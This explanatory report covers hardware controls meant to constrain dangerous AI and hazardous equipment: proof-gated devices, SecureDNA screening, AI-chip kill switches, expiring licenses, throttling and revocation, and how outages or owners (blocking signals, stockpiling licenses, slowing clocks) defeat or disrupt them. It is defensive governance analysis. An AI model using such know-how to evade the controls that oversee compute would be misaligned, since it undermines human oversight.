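# Remote disablement and outage risk in certified device fleets

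## Proof-gated devices and the authority behind them

A proof-gated device runs a program or takes a physical action only after checking a formal proof that the program or action meets a set specification. A formal proof spells out every step of an argument in a logical language, so that a short computer program can check it. Some AI safety researchers want computer chips, laboratory machines and drones to work this way, so that even a hostile and very capable AI system could not use them to cause harm.

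Somebody would have to choose the specification and decide which devices still count as genuine. The authority is whoever can decide, by signing or refusing to sign, which devices, checkers or specifications remain valid. A fleet is all the devices that depend on the same authority. An authority could stop machines that should keep running, and its failure could stop the whole fleet.

### The proposal

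*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) is the best-known statement of the idea. Its argument is based on the fact that a proof can be extremely hard to find but is quick to check, and no amount of intelligence lets a system prove something false. An untrusted AI system can therefore write both a program and its proof, as long as people control the specification and the checker.

They illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the chips in data centers would not run uncertified programs, DNA synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety", and drones would not take off without one. They would apply the scheme first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make those chips and their supply chains.

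The scheme has four parts:

- Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy certain formal specifications.
- Provably compliant hardware is equipment that provably meets a formal specification of its own. One example is a graphics chip that cannot run code without a proof.
- A provable contract is the gate inside the equipment: secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before the action happens. The name comes from the "smart contracts" of blockchains, which are programs that carry out a transaction when set conditions hold.
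- A provable meta-contract governs the making and changing of other contracts. It might fix the voting procedure for an update, or require every contract to obey local law.

Tegmark and Omohundro count it as a strength that the hardware makes violations physically impossible, so compliance does not depend on fear of a court. This also makes mistakes in the rules harder to fix. A human inspector who sees that a rule is not working as intended can make an exception immediately, but a provable contract allows only the exceptions written into it beforehand and can be corrected only through the meta-contract. Whoever holds the votes under the meta-contract therefore holds much of the authority's power.

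### One job through a DNA synthesizer

A benchtop DNA synthesizer is a laboratory machine that builds strands of DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro mention it only as an example, but their definitions determine the order in which a job would proceed.

1. A researcher wants a particular strand. Software prepares a control program, P, that makes the machine add the right bases in the right order, together with a proof that P meets the specification, S. Suppose S requires that no stretch of 50 bases in the finished strand matches an entry on a list of known hazards.
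2. The machine, which already holds S, receives P and the proof. Its checker goes through the proof line by line. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a permitted rule, and the last line must be the statement "P meets S".
3. If any line fails, nothing happens. If every line passes, the secure hardware releases the pumps and P runs.
4. The machine stores a record that P has passed. As Tegmark and Omohundro point out, each program then needs checking only the first time somebody uses it.

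The check doesn't depend on who wrote P, and it needs no network. Necula and Lee (1996) demonstrated this in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, which introduced proof-carrying code as a way for the core of an operating system to accept small programs for sorting network traffic from untrusted sources. The system published its safety policy, each program arrived with a proof that it obeyed the policy, and the system validated the proof "without consulting any external trusted entities". Validation happened once per program and took one to three milliseconds on the machines of the time. The checker can also be small. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one written in 300 lines of Python, whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

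A valid proof also stays valid, because "P meets S" is a mathematical statement about two fixed texts. A synthesizer kept offline for ten years would get the same answer from checking the same proof. Proof checking alone therefore gives nobody the power to stop a device, and that power comes from what designers add around the proof.

### Three decisions that need an authority

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is a good one. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a paper on security software written by AI coding agents, acknowledges that even its strongest proofs do not show that the specification captures the intended standard or that the underlying algorithm is secure.

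Specifications also become outdated. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, compare DNA machines with office printers that reject banknotes. New currencies seldom appear, but biologists regularly discover new viruses, so a hazard list needs constant updating. When the authority replaces S with a stricter S′, the old proof still holds for S, but the device now requires a proof for S′, so every stored approval lapses at once. An authority can therefore stop a fleet without naming any device, by publishing a specification that no existing program can meet.

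**Which devices and checkers are still trusted.** Someone may open a device and copy its secret key, or find a bug that lets a checker accept a false proof. The bug is worse because it casts doubt on every device that uses the same checker. In either case, the authority can issue a revocation, which states that a key, a certificate (a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular device or person) or a device should no longer be trusted. A bank does the same when it cancels a lost payment card, so that shops' terminals stop accepting it even though the card itself hasn't changed.

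An authority may want to stop even a genuine device with a current specification, because a thief has it or because an emergency calls for halting every device. Remote disablement means stopping a device, or removing one of its functions, from a distance and without the holder's consent at that moment. A scooter-rental company does this when it cuts the motor of a scooter that has left the permitted area. A kill switch is any mechanism that lets someone other than the holder disable a device this way. One application Tegmark and Omohundro suggest is a kill switch for AI chips. The chips would need a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens, a form of license, and the issuer could shut them all down by halting the supply.

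In SecureDNA, the screening system that Baum and colleagues describe, an authority makes all three decisions, though the system uses no proofs of safety. The group ran a prototype on more than 67 million base pairs of real DNA orders. A synthesizer scrambles short pieces of the requested sequence with the help of several key servers, then sends them to a database of hazards scrambled in the same way. The database server returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", and that answer is final for a benchtop machine, so the people who maintain the database set the current specification. The SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland issues certificates to synthesizer makers, and each machine gets a certificate that it sends with every request. Laboratories approved to handle a dangerous organism can get past a denial with a signed exemption, which depends on a chain of certificates running from the foundation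 through national and local biosafety officials.

The system also exposes a weakness in the basement example. A synthesizer can check a proof offline against a specification it holds, but here part of the specification is secret. Baum and colleagues want to keep the hazard list out of the machine because somebody could extract it and learn which sequences are dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro would let contracts check zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim without revealing the data behind it. Even so, whoever holds the secret list would have to take part in making each proof. The laboratory would need a network connection to produce the proof rather than to check it, and would still depend on somebody else's server to print a new sequence.

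### When the authority is silent

Any device that relies on an authority needs a rule for what to do when it gets no response. For example, an office badge reader that normally checks a central server to determine whom to admit needs a rule for when its connection to the server is down.

A device that cannot confirm permission fails open if it runs without the check, as when a door unlocks for everybody. It fails closed if it stops, as when the door stays shut to everybody. It fails static if it keeps enforcing the last rules it received. For example, the door's reader may go on admitting the people on the last list it downloaded, so an employee dismissed this morning can still get in and one hired this morning can't.

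A single device can mix these rules. A drone might fail static on its specification, continuing to fly under last month's version, and fail closed on its permission to fly. The right choice depends on what the device does and how much harm stopping it wrongly would cause.

SecureDNA fails closed, and its designers recognized the danger of an outage. They first describe a simpler version with a single key server, nicknamed Kate, and note that "if Kate is offline, global synthesis stops". Their final design splits the key among several servers, a set number of which must respond. In their example, any three of five are enough, so two can be down without interrupting service. A third failure would stop every machine that relies on them. Each request must also reach a database server.

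### Abuse risk and outage risk

An authority can stop devices that should be running in two ways. Abuse risk is the risk that the authority decides to stop them, whether by mistake, out of malice or under a government order, or that someone who has stolen its signing key does so in its name. Outage risk is the risk that the authority fails, through a crashed server, a lapsed certificate or a bankruptcy, and devices halt without anyone having decided to stop them.

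Remote disablement and outages need separate treatment because a fix for one can worsen the other. If devices run until they receive a stop order, requiring several officials to sign the order makes a wrongful stop less likely, and an outage at the authority stops nothing, though it may leave a dangerous device running. If devices run only while fresh permission keeps arriving, requiring several signatures on each permission keeps a lone corrupt official from reviving a banned device, but it also adds people and machines whose absence can halt the fleet. When permission needs three of five signers, any three who refuse or fall ill can stop every device, and when it needs all five, any one of them can.

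Outsiders without the authority's keys can also cause a stoppage. Tegmark and Omohundro want devices to detect tampering with sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, acceleration and pressure, and to erase their cryptographic keys in response. For some equipment they suggest fuses or other destructive elements that permanently disable the hardware. They concede that this "risks becoming a denial-of-service vector", meaning a way for attackers to make a service unavailable. A saboteur who can't make a synthesizer print a forbidden sequence might still be able to heat or shake it until it disables itself.

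They answer that destructive elements generally make physical attacks less rewarding. That seems right for a thief who wants to use the machine, but destructive elements do not help against someone who wants to stop it. A burnt-out fuse also needs a repair visit, unlike a mistaken revocation.

### Where the evidence has to come from

Nobody has deployed a proof-gated fleet. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that some components of their scheme "don't yet exist", and the progress they hoped for has come mainly in software. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems given only a formal specification could produce both a program and a valid proof in 82% of attempts in Dafny (a language built for verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those figures are a year old, and they cover generating proofs, not building devices that require them.

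Proofs already help justify flying software on drones. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes drones at NASA's Langley Research Center that carried monitors, small programs that warned of dangerous changes of flight mode, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify flying the monitors, the team supplied a proof that the monitors' code was correct, along with randomized tests for crashes and excessive memory use. The proof went to the people deciding whether the monitors could fly, rather than to a checker aboard the drone.

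On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a rule that places a similar gate on DNA synthesizers, though it relies on screening instead of proofs. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, a benchtop machine must reject any job that a verified screener has not authorized. Limited offline use is possible under conditions that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. This federal agency will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screeners. The policy binds only recipients of federal life-sciences money and takes full effect in October 2027, so it has no operating record yet. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that it does not cover synthesizers already in laboratories.

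Most of the evidence therefore has to come from other connected devices (farm machines, vehicles, satellite terminals and household products) that somebody disabled remotely or that stopped working when the service behind them failed. These cases are a fair guide to revocation and permission to run, which can work in much the same way whether or not the device has checked a proof first. They are a weaker guide to disputes over the specification, because makers of ordinary devices change the rules with a software update, without requiring a new proof from every program.

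## How a device is stopped from a distance

An authority can stop a device by ordering it to halt, by telling other machines not to trust it, by letting its permission run out, by replacing its software, or by withholding a service it needs.

Most of these methods rely on digital signatures. The authority keeps a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. Each device holds the matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to produce them. The device can therefore verify that a message came from the authority however it arrives, even on a memory stick.

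| Method | What the authority sends | What the device checks | If nothing arrives | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | A signed order to halt | The signature, the device named and whether the order is new | The device keeps running | Send an order to restart, unless the stop destroyed a part |
| Revocation list | A signed list of serial numbers | Whether a certificate's number is on the list | The device goes on using the last list | Lift the revocation if the rules allow it, or issue a new certificate |
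| Expiring license | A signed permission for a set time or amount of work | The signature, and whether the license is unused and meant for this device | The device stops or slows down when its current license runs out | Issue a new license |
| Update that removes a function | Signed software without the function | The signature and the version number | The device keeps the function, unless updates are compulsory | Issue another update |
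| Refusal of service | Nothing | Whether a valid reply has come | The device loses whatever needed the service | Start answering again |

### Stop commands

A stop command is addressed to one device or a whole fleet. The device checks the command's signature, that the command applies to it, and that the command is new, usually by reading a date or number inside it. Without the last check, an old command could stop the device a second time.

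In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) designed circuits that slow an AI chip on command. They expect most of the delay to come from the signature check, because the switch acts within a single clock cycle, the basic tick of a chip's circuits.

A device keeps running if the stop command never reaches it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) rejects stop commands for AI chips because the owner "ultimately controls what information reaches" the device. Stop commands work well when the owner wants them to, as when a company locks its stolen laptops, but they are poorly suited to cases where the authority suspects the owner.

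A stopped device can start again when the authority sends a restart order, if it still listens for messages and hasn't destroyed part of itself. Petrie and colleagues propose a design called flexHEG, which seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the chip's secret keys and can blow tiny fuses that disable the chip permanently. The design keeps this mechanism separate from the second processor so that no remote order, whether mistaken or malicious, can trigger it.

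An earlier memo on the same idea, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), was more drastic. One of its options was a nanothermite charge that would burn out the chip. A powered circuit would hold the charge back, so a loss of power would set it off. The memo called for a backup supply such as batteries, but a flat battery could still have destroyed a chip whose owner had done nothing wrong.

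### Revocation lists

Machines use a revocation list to check which certificates they should stop accepting. In the OPC Foundation's *Certificate Revocation List (CRL)*, part of a communication standard for industrial machines, the list holds the serial numbers of certificates that an authority issued but no longer considers valid.

Other machines usually enforce the list. Suppose a DNA synthesizer sends its certificate, number 5083, to a screening server. The server finds 5083 on the latest list and refuses to screen the order, so the synthesizer can't print it. The synthesizer itself has received no message. A device that never needs to prove its identity to another machine would keep working, unless its maker had built it to check the list for its own number and stop if it finds it.

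On a proof-gated device, the list could also name a version of the proof checker. Every device with that version would then have to reject new proofs until it received a replacement checker, so one entry on the list could stop a whole fleet.

A machine that doesn't receive the new list normally fails static, meaning it keeps applying the old one. This creates a revocation delay, the time a device keeps working after the authority decides to stop it. If the authority publishes a list every Monday and decides on Tuesday to revoke a certificate, the device keeps working for at least six more days. Designers can limit the delay by having machines reject every certificate once their list is more than, say, ten days old, but then a late list stops genuine devices too.

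Whether the authority can reverse a revocation depends on the rules for the certificates. RFC 5280, the internet standard for revocation lists, includes a "hold" that the authority can later lift. Mozilla's *Banned Revocation Reasons* notes that the rules for website certificates don't allow holds, so a website whose certificate was revoked by mistake needs a new one. Replacing a certificate is easy for a website, but for a fleet of sealed machines that accept new certificates only in a secure workshop, it could mean shipping every machine back. A fleet's authority therefore has good reason to allow holds.

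### Why AI chip designs use expiring licenses

A device with an expiring license stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the pedal or handle that stops a train if the driver releases it.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chose licenses because "there is not a reliable way to send an 'off' signal" to a chip in an unknown place that is shielded from radio signals and has no internet connection. A licensed chip needs no such signal because it stops unless its license is renewed. The authority doesn't have to find the chip, and an owner can't keep it running by blocking the authority's messages, since that also blocks new licenses. However, the chip also stops if the authority fails to send a new license for some innocent reason.

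*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, was valid and up to date. Where the rules required an operating license, it would also check the license. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

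The license would be a key, much like a product key for commercial software, that the chip's maker or a regulator renewed periodically. The issuer could stop renewing it if, for example, the owner had bought the chip in violation of an export agreement. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate security into the hardware.

### A license counted in clock cycles

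Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version of such a license. It is a small file with three fields: the ID of the chip it is for, the license's own ID and the number of clock cycles it allows. One or more regulators sign the file. The chip then goes through these steps:

1. When it starts up, or when it has used up its current allowance, it looks in its own memory for an unused license.
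2. It checks that the device ID in the license matches its own, so a license for one chip does nothing on another.
3. It checks that the license ID is higher than that of any license it has used before and that the allowance makes sense (it can't be negative, for instance). It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
4. If the license passes, the chip permanently records its ID, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally. The meter counts down with every clock cycle.
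5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it sends an error message asking for more and does no computation until it gets one.

Petrie's example license gives one chip 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use them up in just under six days. Petrie chose cycles as the unit because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use. A finer measure would add little when the only aim is to switch chips on or off.

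Because each new license must have a higher ID than the last one loaded, nobody can use a license twice, but operators must also load licenses in order. If an operator loads license 8 before license 7, the chip will never accept license 7. An authority that sends out licenses in batches would have to plan for this mistake.

The chip needs no connection, which is why Petrie and others call the scheme "offline licensing". An owner could email a list of device IDs to the regulator and load the licenses that came back by hand. The chip could store several licenses so that work didn't stop between them, but each stored license delays when the regulator can stop the chip. A halted chip is undamaged and works again as soon as it has a new license.

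Chipmakers could distribute licenses from their existing servers, but Petrie thinks they probably shouldn't decide who gets one, because refusing a customer could bring them bad publicity. If a regulator signs the licenses and a company delivers them, a failure at either organization can stop the supply.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie's hardware design from 2025 moves the check out of the firmware and into the circuits. Each chip would contain thousands of "security blocks", small circuits that each control a simple but essential operation, such as addition or sending data from one part of the chip to another. Each block decides for itself whether it has permission to work:

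1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The chip sends the nonce to the authority, probably through the chip's owner. The authority signs a license that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature and the nonce, then adds the license's allowance to its own.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and the chip as a whole can no longer compute correctly.

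Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use fewer than 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, or about 0.5% of its area.

Spreading the switch across so many blocks makes it much harder to remove, but also creates more places where a fault can stop a legitimate user. Suppose each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly staying off. A chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1% chance of containing at least one such block, and one could be enough to spoil the chip's results. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use, and expects the tests chipmakers already use on other standard circuits to keep the risk down. Those tests may well be enough for manufacturing defects, which chipmakers can find before they sell the chip. A design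 error that appears only after years of use would be more serious, because every chip would share it and no update could change the circuits.

The public key is also part of the circuits, so the authority can't replace it. If the authority lost every copy of the matching private key, its chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several distant places.

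No chip with these blocks exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists hardware off-switches under "requires R&D", its category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

### What happens after a power cut

A power cut at a data center would set every allowance in Petrie's hardware design to zero. When the power came back, each block would generate a new nonce, and licenses from before the cut would no longer match. Every chip at the site would need new licenses at the same moment, even if it had days of permission left before the cut. Data centers have batteries and generators, so a short failure of the public supply wouldn't normally cause such a cut, but a fire, a flood or a fault in the backup system could.

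A fleet of a million chips would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, if each chip had a thousand blocks and each block needed two licenses a day. Petrie makes these assumptions to estimate how often a nonce might repeat. If a site with 100,000 of those chips lost power, it would need 100 million signatures before all its chips could restart. An authority with just enough capacity for the average load would take 72 minutes to produce them, and during that time it could serve nobody else. Extra signing capacity would solve this part of the problem, but it wouldn't help if the same disaster had cut the site's connection to the authority.

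The firmware design handles a power cut better. A chip loses the rest of its current license, but it can start the next one from memory without contacting anybody. With licenses like the one in Petrie's example, it would lose less than six days' allowance. Petrie suggests that chips without secure memory for recording used licenses request new permission at every start, which would give them the same problem as the hardware design.

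Petrie also sketches a security block that makes each nonce from a fixed ID and a counter instead of a random number. The authority could predict these nonces, so it could in principle sign a few licenses in advance and leave them at the site for emergencies. As with the firmware design, the site could also use those licenses to keep running after the authority decided to stop it.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

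*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that, when its license expires, shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until it gets a new license. The paper divides any such scheme into licenses, meters and "throttling actions", which are whatever the chip does when it has no valid license. A throttling action could limit everything the chip does or only one function, such as moving data in and out of memory.

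A scheme that slows a chip down can use the same license as the CNAS scheme and differ only in the last step, where the CNAS module blocks the chip. According to Ansari, a report by the research organization RAND, published in January 2024 like the CNAS report, described a scheme in which unlicensed chips fall back to 1% of their normal performance.

A cluster of 100,000 chips running at 1% of normal capacity does the work of 1,000 chips. That is too little to train a leading AI model in a useful amount of time, but it may be enough for the operator to save its data, shut down jobs in an orderly way and keep a small service running. A wrongful stop or an outage that left the chips running at 1% would still be expensive, but less harmful than a complete halt.

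Companies already sell products that work similarly. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip. NVIDIA's virtual GPUs, which let a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a shared server) use some or all of a graphics chip, are a closer equivalent. According to NVIDIA's *Licensing*, a virtual machine that starts without a license has full performance for 20 minutes, then its computing performance drops to an idle level. A licensed machine that loses contact with the license server also slows down unless it reconnects within a grace period. Full performance returns as soon as the machine gets a valid license.

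In version 16 of the same software, NVIDIA reduces performance in stages. After 20 minutes without a license, it limits graphics to 15 frames a second and slows down computing tasks. After 24 hours, the limit falls to three frames a second. The stages give an administrator time to notice and fix the problem while the machine is still partly usable. But the slowdown can leave a chip at an idle level, which is practically a stop for somebody running a long calculation.

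Ma, Forzani and colleagues aim for finer control. In simulations of an NVIDIA A100 chip, they restricted parts of the memory system to as little as an eighth of their normal capacity or speed, which reduced performance by up to 80%. Slowing the chip's shared cache, a small and fast memory, cut a language model's text generation speed by 80% but had almost no effect on how fast it read its input. Shrinking the cache instead slowed the reading of input and had almost no effect on text generation.

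Ma, Forzani and colleagues argue that an authority that is unsure whether an AI system is dangerous could slow the system down while investigating. A full shutdown would also halt harmless work on the same chip. They designed their circuits to respond to a trigger, but the circuits could also take effect when a license expired.

Slowing a device down is useful only if the danger depends on how much work it does. This is largely true of training AI models, but not of a DNA synthesizer, which could still make a short dangerous strand at a hundredth of its normal speed. A drone with 1% of its power would fall. For those machines, a reduced mode has to limit which actions are possible. The synthesizer might print only sequences it had printed before, and the drone might only land.

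Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe a "baseline ruleset" for AI chips, which would let a chip without a current license still run in clusters too small to be dangerous, or run particular programs that the authorities had signed as safe. They compare it to a "bill of rights" because the authorities couldn't take these uses away. The same protection would keep the authorities from reliably correcting a mistake in the rules, since owners could decline the correction and carry on under the old ones. In a proof-gated device, the baseline would be a specification that nobody could replace, so an error in it would be permanent.

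### Updates that remove a function

An update can remove one function and leave the rest of the device working. The maker or authority sends signed software, and the device checks the signature and version number before installing it. For example, an update to a drone might lower its maximum altitude. A stricter specification for a proof-gated device would arrive the same way.

If the update never arrives, the device keeps the function, so an authority that wants to be sure of removing it has to make updates compulsory. Under the flexHEG design, a chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working, and the authority could lengthen or shorten that interval. A compulsory update therefore behaves like a license that has to be renewed. If a software fault prevented the authority from publishing an update, or if several governments had to sign it and couldn't agree on the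 contents, every chip in the fleet would stop when the interval ended. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips with expired rules could fall back on the baseline ruleset instead of stopping.

The holder usually can't reverse an update. Petrie's firmware design, like many existing devices, uses a version counter that can only go up. Once an update has raised the counter, the chip rejects all older software, even if it has a genuine signature. This prevents chips from returning to versions with known security holes, but it also prevents holders from restoring a function that an update removed. Only the organization that signs the software can restore the function, by issuing a newer version. If a faulty update leaves a device unable to install anything, somebody has to repair it in person.

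An update can also add a kill switch to a device sold without one. Petrie designed the firmware license to be delivered by update, and thought it could reach new and existing chips within a year if they had protected memory and checked their firmware at startup. NVIDIA's public documentation implied that the H100 met both conditions. Petrie suggested that governments could compel owners of chips already in use to install the update. Failing that, governments could make installation a condition of approval for future chip purchases, and the chip's warranty could depend on it too. A buyer who wants to know whether an authority can disable a device therefore needs to ask both whether it has a kill switch today and who can sign its updates.

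### Refusal of service

If a device needs a reply from a server before it can work, whoever runs the server can stop the device by not replying. The operators of SecureDNA, the DNA screening system, can stop synthesizers this way.

Location checks for AI chips would also make it possible to disable them remotely. A chip would exchange messages with "landmarks", trusted servers in known places, and measure how long each exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the landmark. A chip that couldn't prove it was in a permitted area would switch to a restricted mode. Petrie and colleagues point out that if the messages identify the chip, the landmarks could shut down a particular chip by not replying to it.

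They suggest making the messages anonymous so that a landmark can't identify which chip it would be ignoring, though they concede that an authority might refuse to answer any anonymous messages. They also suggest that chips could accept landmarks run by several states. A chip that needed only one of five landmarks would keep working if the other four refused to answer or broke down, so this measure reduces the risk of both abuse and outages.

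Location checks can also stop a chip that is in a permitted location. Congestion or an indirect route slows the exchange and makes the chip seem farther away. O'Gara and colleagues note that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements fail to rule that out. The researchers list the disruption from false alarms as an open research question.

Refusal is the easiest of the five methods to reverse, since the device can resume work as soon as the server answers. It is also the hardest to control, because it needs no signature. An employee who can change the server's settings may be able to do it alone. The other methods require signing keys, and a fleet can be set up so that several key holders must agree. The device can't distinguish a refusal from a crashed server or a broken cable, and its owner has no signed order to show a court.

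## How long a permission to operate should last

A device that stops receiving new licenses can't distinguish a refusal to renew from an outage. If the device needs a license to run and only the license's expiry can stop it, it runs for the same time in both cases. Licenses that let an innocent laboratory work through a week-long outage therefore also let a laboratory work for at least a week after the authority has decided to stop it.

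### The arithmetic

Suppose every license lasts for a time L, and every device gets a new one at a shorter interval r. For example, if L is 7 days and r is 1 day, a device always has between six and seven days left on its license.

The authority then falls silent for a time D. A device that renewed a days ago has L − a days left, and it stops if that is less than D. If the fleet's renewals fall evenly over time, a is equally likely to be anything from 0 to r. No device stops while D is at most L − r. After that, the share of the fleet that has stopped is

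(D − (L − r)) / r

and it reaches 1, the whole fleet, when D = L.

If the authority decides to refuse a device, that device also has L − a days left on its permission, so the revocation delay is between L − r and L days.

| License length (L) | Renewal interval (r) | Outage (D) | Share stopped | Revocation delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 6.5 days | 50% | 6 to 7 days |
| 7 days | 1 day | 8 days | 100% | 6 to 7 days |
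| 30 days | 30 days | 8 days | 27% | 0 to 30 days |
| 90 days | 7 days | 8 days | 0% | 83 to 90 days |

In the first row, nothing stops for six days, then half the fleet stops in the next 12 hours, losing six hours per stopped device on average. In the third row, devices renew only when their licenses expire, so L − r is zero and the formula reduces to D/L, or 8/30. The first devices stop as soon as the outage begins, and the average loss among all that stop is four days. The outage would stop no devices in the last row, but the authority would need about three months to stop one.

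Renewing only at expiry wastes most of a license's protection against outages. If the fleet with 30-day licenses renewed every day, no device would stop until the 29th day of an outage, and the longest revocation delay would still be 30 days. But the authority would have to sign 30 times as many licenses, and the average revocation delay would rise from 15 days to 29.5.

Even with frequent renewal, no license length L can both keep a fleet running through every outage of up to a week and stop every condemned device within a day. The first requires L − r to be at least seven days, and the second requires L to be at most one day.

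### Leases and short-lived certificates

Permissions that expire on their own go back at least to *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989), which deals with a file server shared by many workstations. A workstation could safely use its own copy of a file only if nobody had changed the original. The server granted it a lease, which guaranteed that for, say, ten seconds nobody would change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashed and could not approve a change, the server waited for the lease to expire and then allowed the change.

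Gray and Cheriton wanted short leases because long ones kept other users waiting after a crash. Very short leases needed constant renewal, but a lease of a few seconds avoided most of that overhead. For one workstation's traffic, a ten-second lease cut the messages needed to keep copies up to date by 90% compared with using no leases. The server's total load was then within 5% of the load with leases that never expired.

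A licensed machine stops working when its license runs out, so the license has to last longer than it takes people to repair the authority that issues it. Ten seconds would be far too short for a fleet of such machines. An expired lease is less disruptive for a workstation, which only has to check with the server before using its copy of the data again.

Kolkman (2012), in *DNSSEC Operational Practices, Version 2*, starts from that repair time. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, and those signatures expire. Kolkman advises asking when somebody will notice that signing has failed and when somebody can act, allowing for long weekends and the time needed to fetch backups. The answer "could easily suggest" a minimum of a few days. The maximum depends on how much harm an attacker could do by presenting an old signature that is still valid.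 Kolkman also does the subtraction above in different terms, treating the time left for repairs as the shortest remaining life of any signature rather than the signatures' full validity period.

Kolkman notes that short signature validity periods put more of the risk on the operator who issues the signatures, while long ones put more of it on a customer whose key has leaked, so some operators might charge different prices for different periods. A fleet's authority could also vary the length of its licenses, giving long ones to machines that are dangerous to stop and short ones to machines that are dangerous to leave running.

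Website certificate lifetimes have become much shorter in the past two years. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues certificates for free, is reducing its default lifetime from 90 days to 45. Since January 2026, it has also offered certificates that last 160 hours, a little under seven days. According to Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, it offers them because revocation is unreliable, so many browsers and other programs keep trusting a certificate with a stolen key until it expires. The short certificates remain optional because many website operators haven't automated their renewals.

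Certbot, a program that renews certificates automatically, renews them when a third of their lifetime is left, or half if the lifetime is under ten days, as Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs* reported. It renews a 90-day certificate after 60 days (r = 60 days), so a website can keep running through a 30-day outage and a thief can use a stolen key for 30 to 90 days. With a 160-hour certificate, the website can keep running through an 80-hour outage and the thief can use the key for 80 to 160 hours.

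On 8 May 2026, a fault in some newly issued certificates led Let's Encrypt to stop all issuance for about two and a half hours, according to Encryption Consulting, a company that sells certificate services. By the formula, the outage was far too short to affect any website that renewed on Certbot's schedule, even with the shortest-lived certificates. However, a website that needed its first certificate during the outage had to wait.

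All of this assumes that the device measures time correctly. Gray and Cheriton note that a workstation with a slow clock may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. They treat this as a rare fault, but the owner of a licensed device might slow the clock deliberately. Petrie's designs for AI chips count clock cycles or operations instead of calendar time. If a chip runs at half speed, a license that counts cycles lasts twice as long. This doubles both the chip's outage tolerance and its revocation delay, although the chip does no more work in total.

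### Licenses that expire together

The formula fails when many devices renew at the same moment. If all the licenses in the fleet that renews its 30-day licenses only at expiry expire on the last day of the month, an eight-day outage stops the whole fleet if it includes that day and otherwise stops no devices. The average share stopped over many outages is still about 27%, but roughly one outage in four stops every device. A hospital that has two machines so that one can replace the other loses both at once.

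Authorities might choose a common expiry date for convenience, as with permits that run to the end of a calendar year. A shared event can also create one by accident. After a power cut at a site that uses the hardware off-switch Petrie proposed, all the chips get new licenses at about the same time, and their later renewals stay close together. An outage at the authority has the same effect on a whole fleet, because everyone renews when the service comes back.

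Some DNSSEC software deals with this by randomly varying how long each signature lasts, within a small range that Kolkman calls the jitter interval, but some signatures then expire early. If a license can be up to j shorter than L, the longest outage that stops no devices falls from L − r to L − r − j. With seven-day licenses, daily renewal and up to 12 hours of jitter, it falls from six days to five and a half.

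### Stored licenses

Owners can protect themselves against outages by saving licenses for later. A chip with three unused seven-day licenses can run for 21 days after its current license expires. Stockpiling delays revocation by the same amount, because the chip can keep using its saved licenses after the authority decides to disable it.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, recognized that owners could stockpile licenses in case regulators stopped approving them. As a remedy, Petrie suggests attestation, a report that the chip signs with its own secret key. The regulator would issue more licenses only after the report showed that the chip had used the earlier ones. This limits the stockpile to a size the regulator chooses. Licenses that expire on a calendar date are harder to hoard because they run out even if unused.

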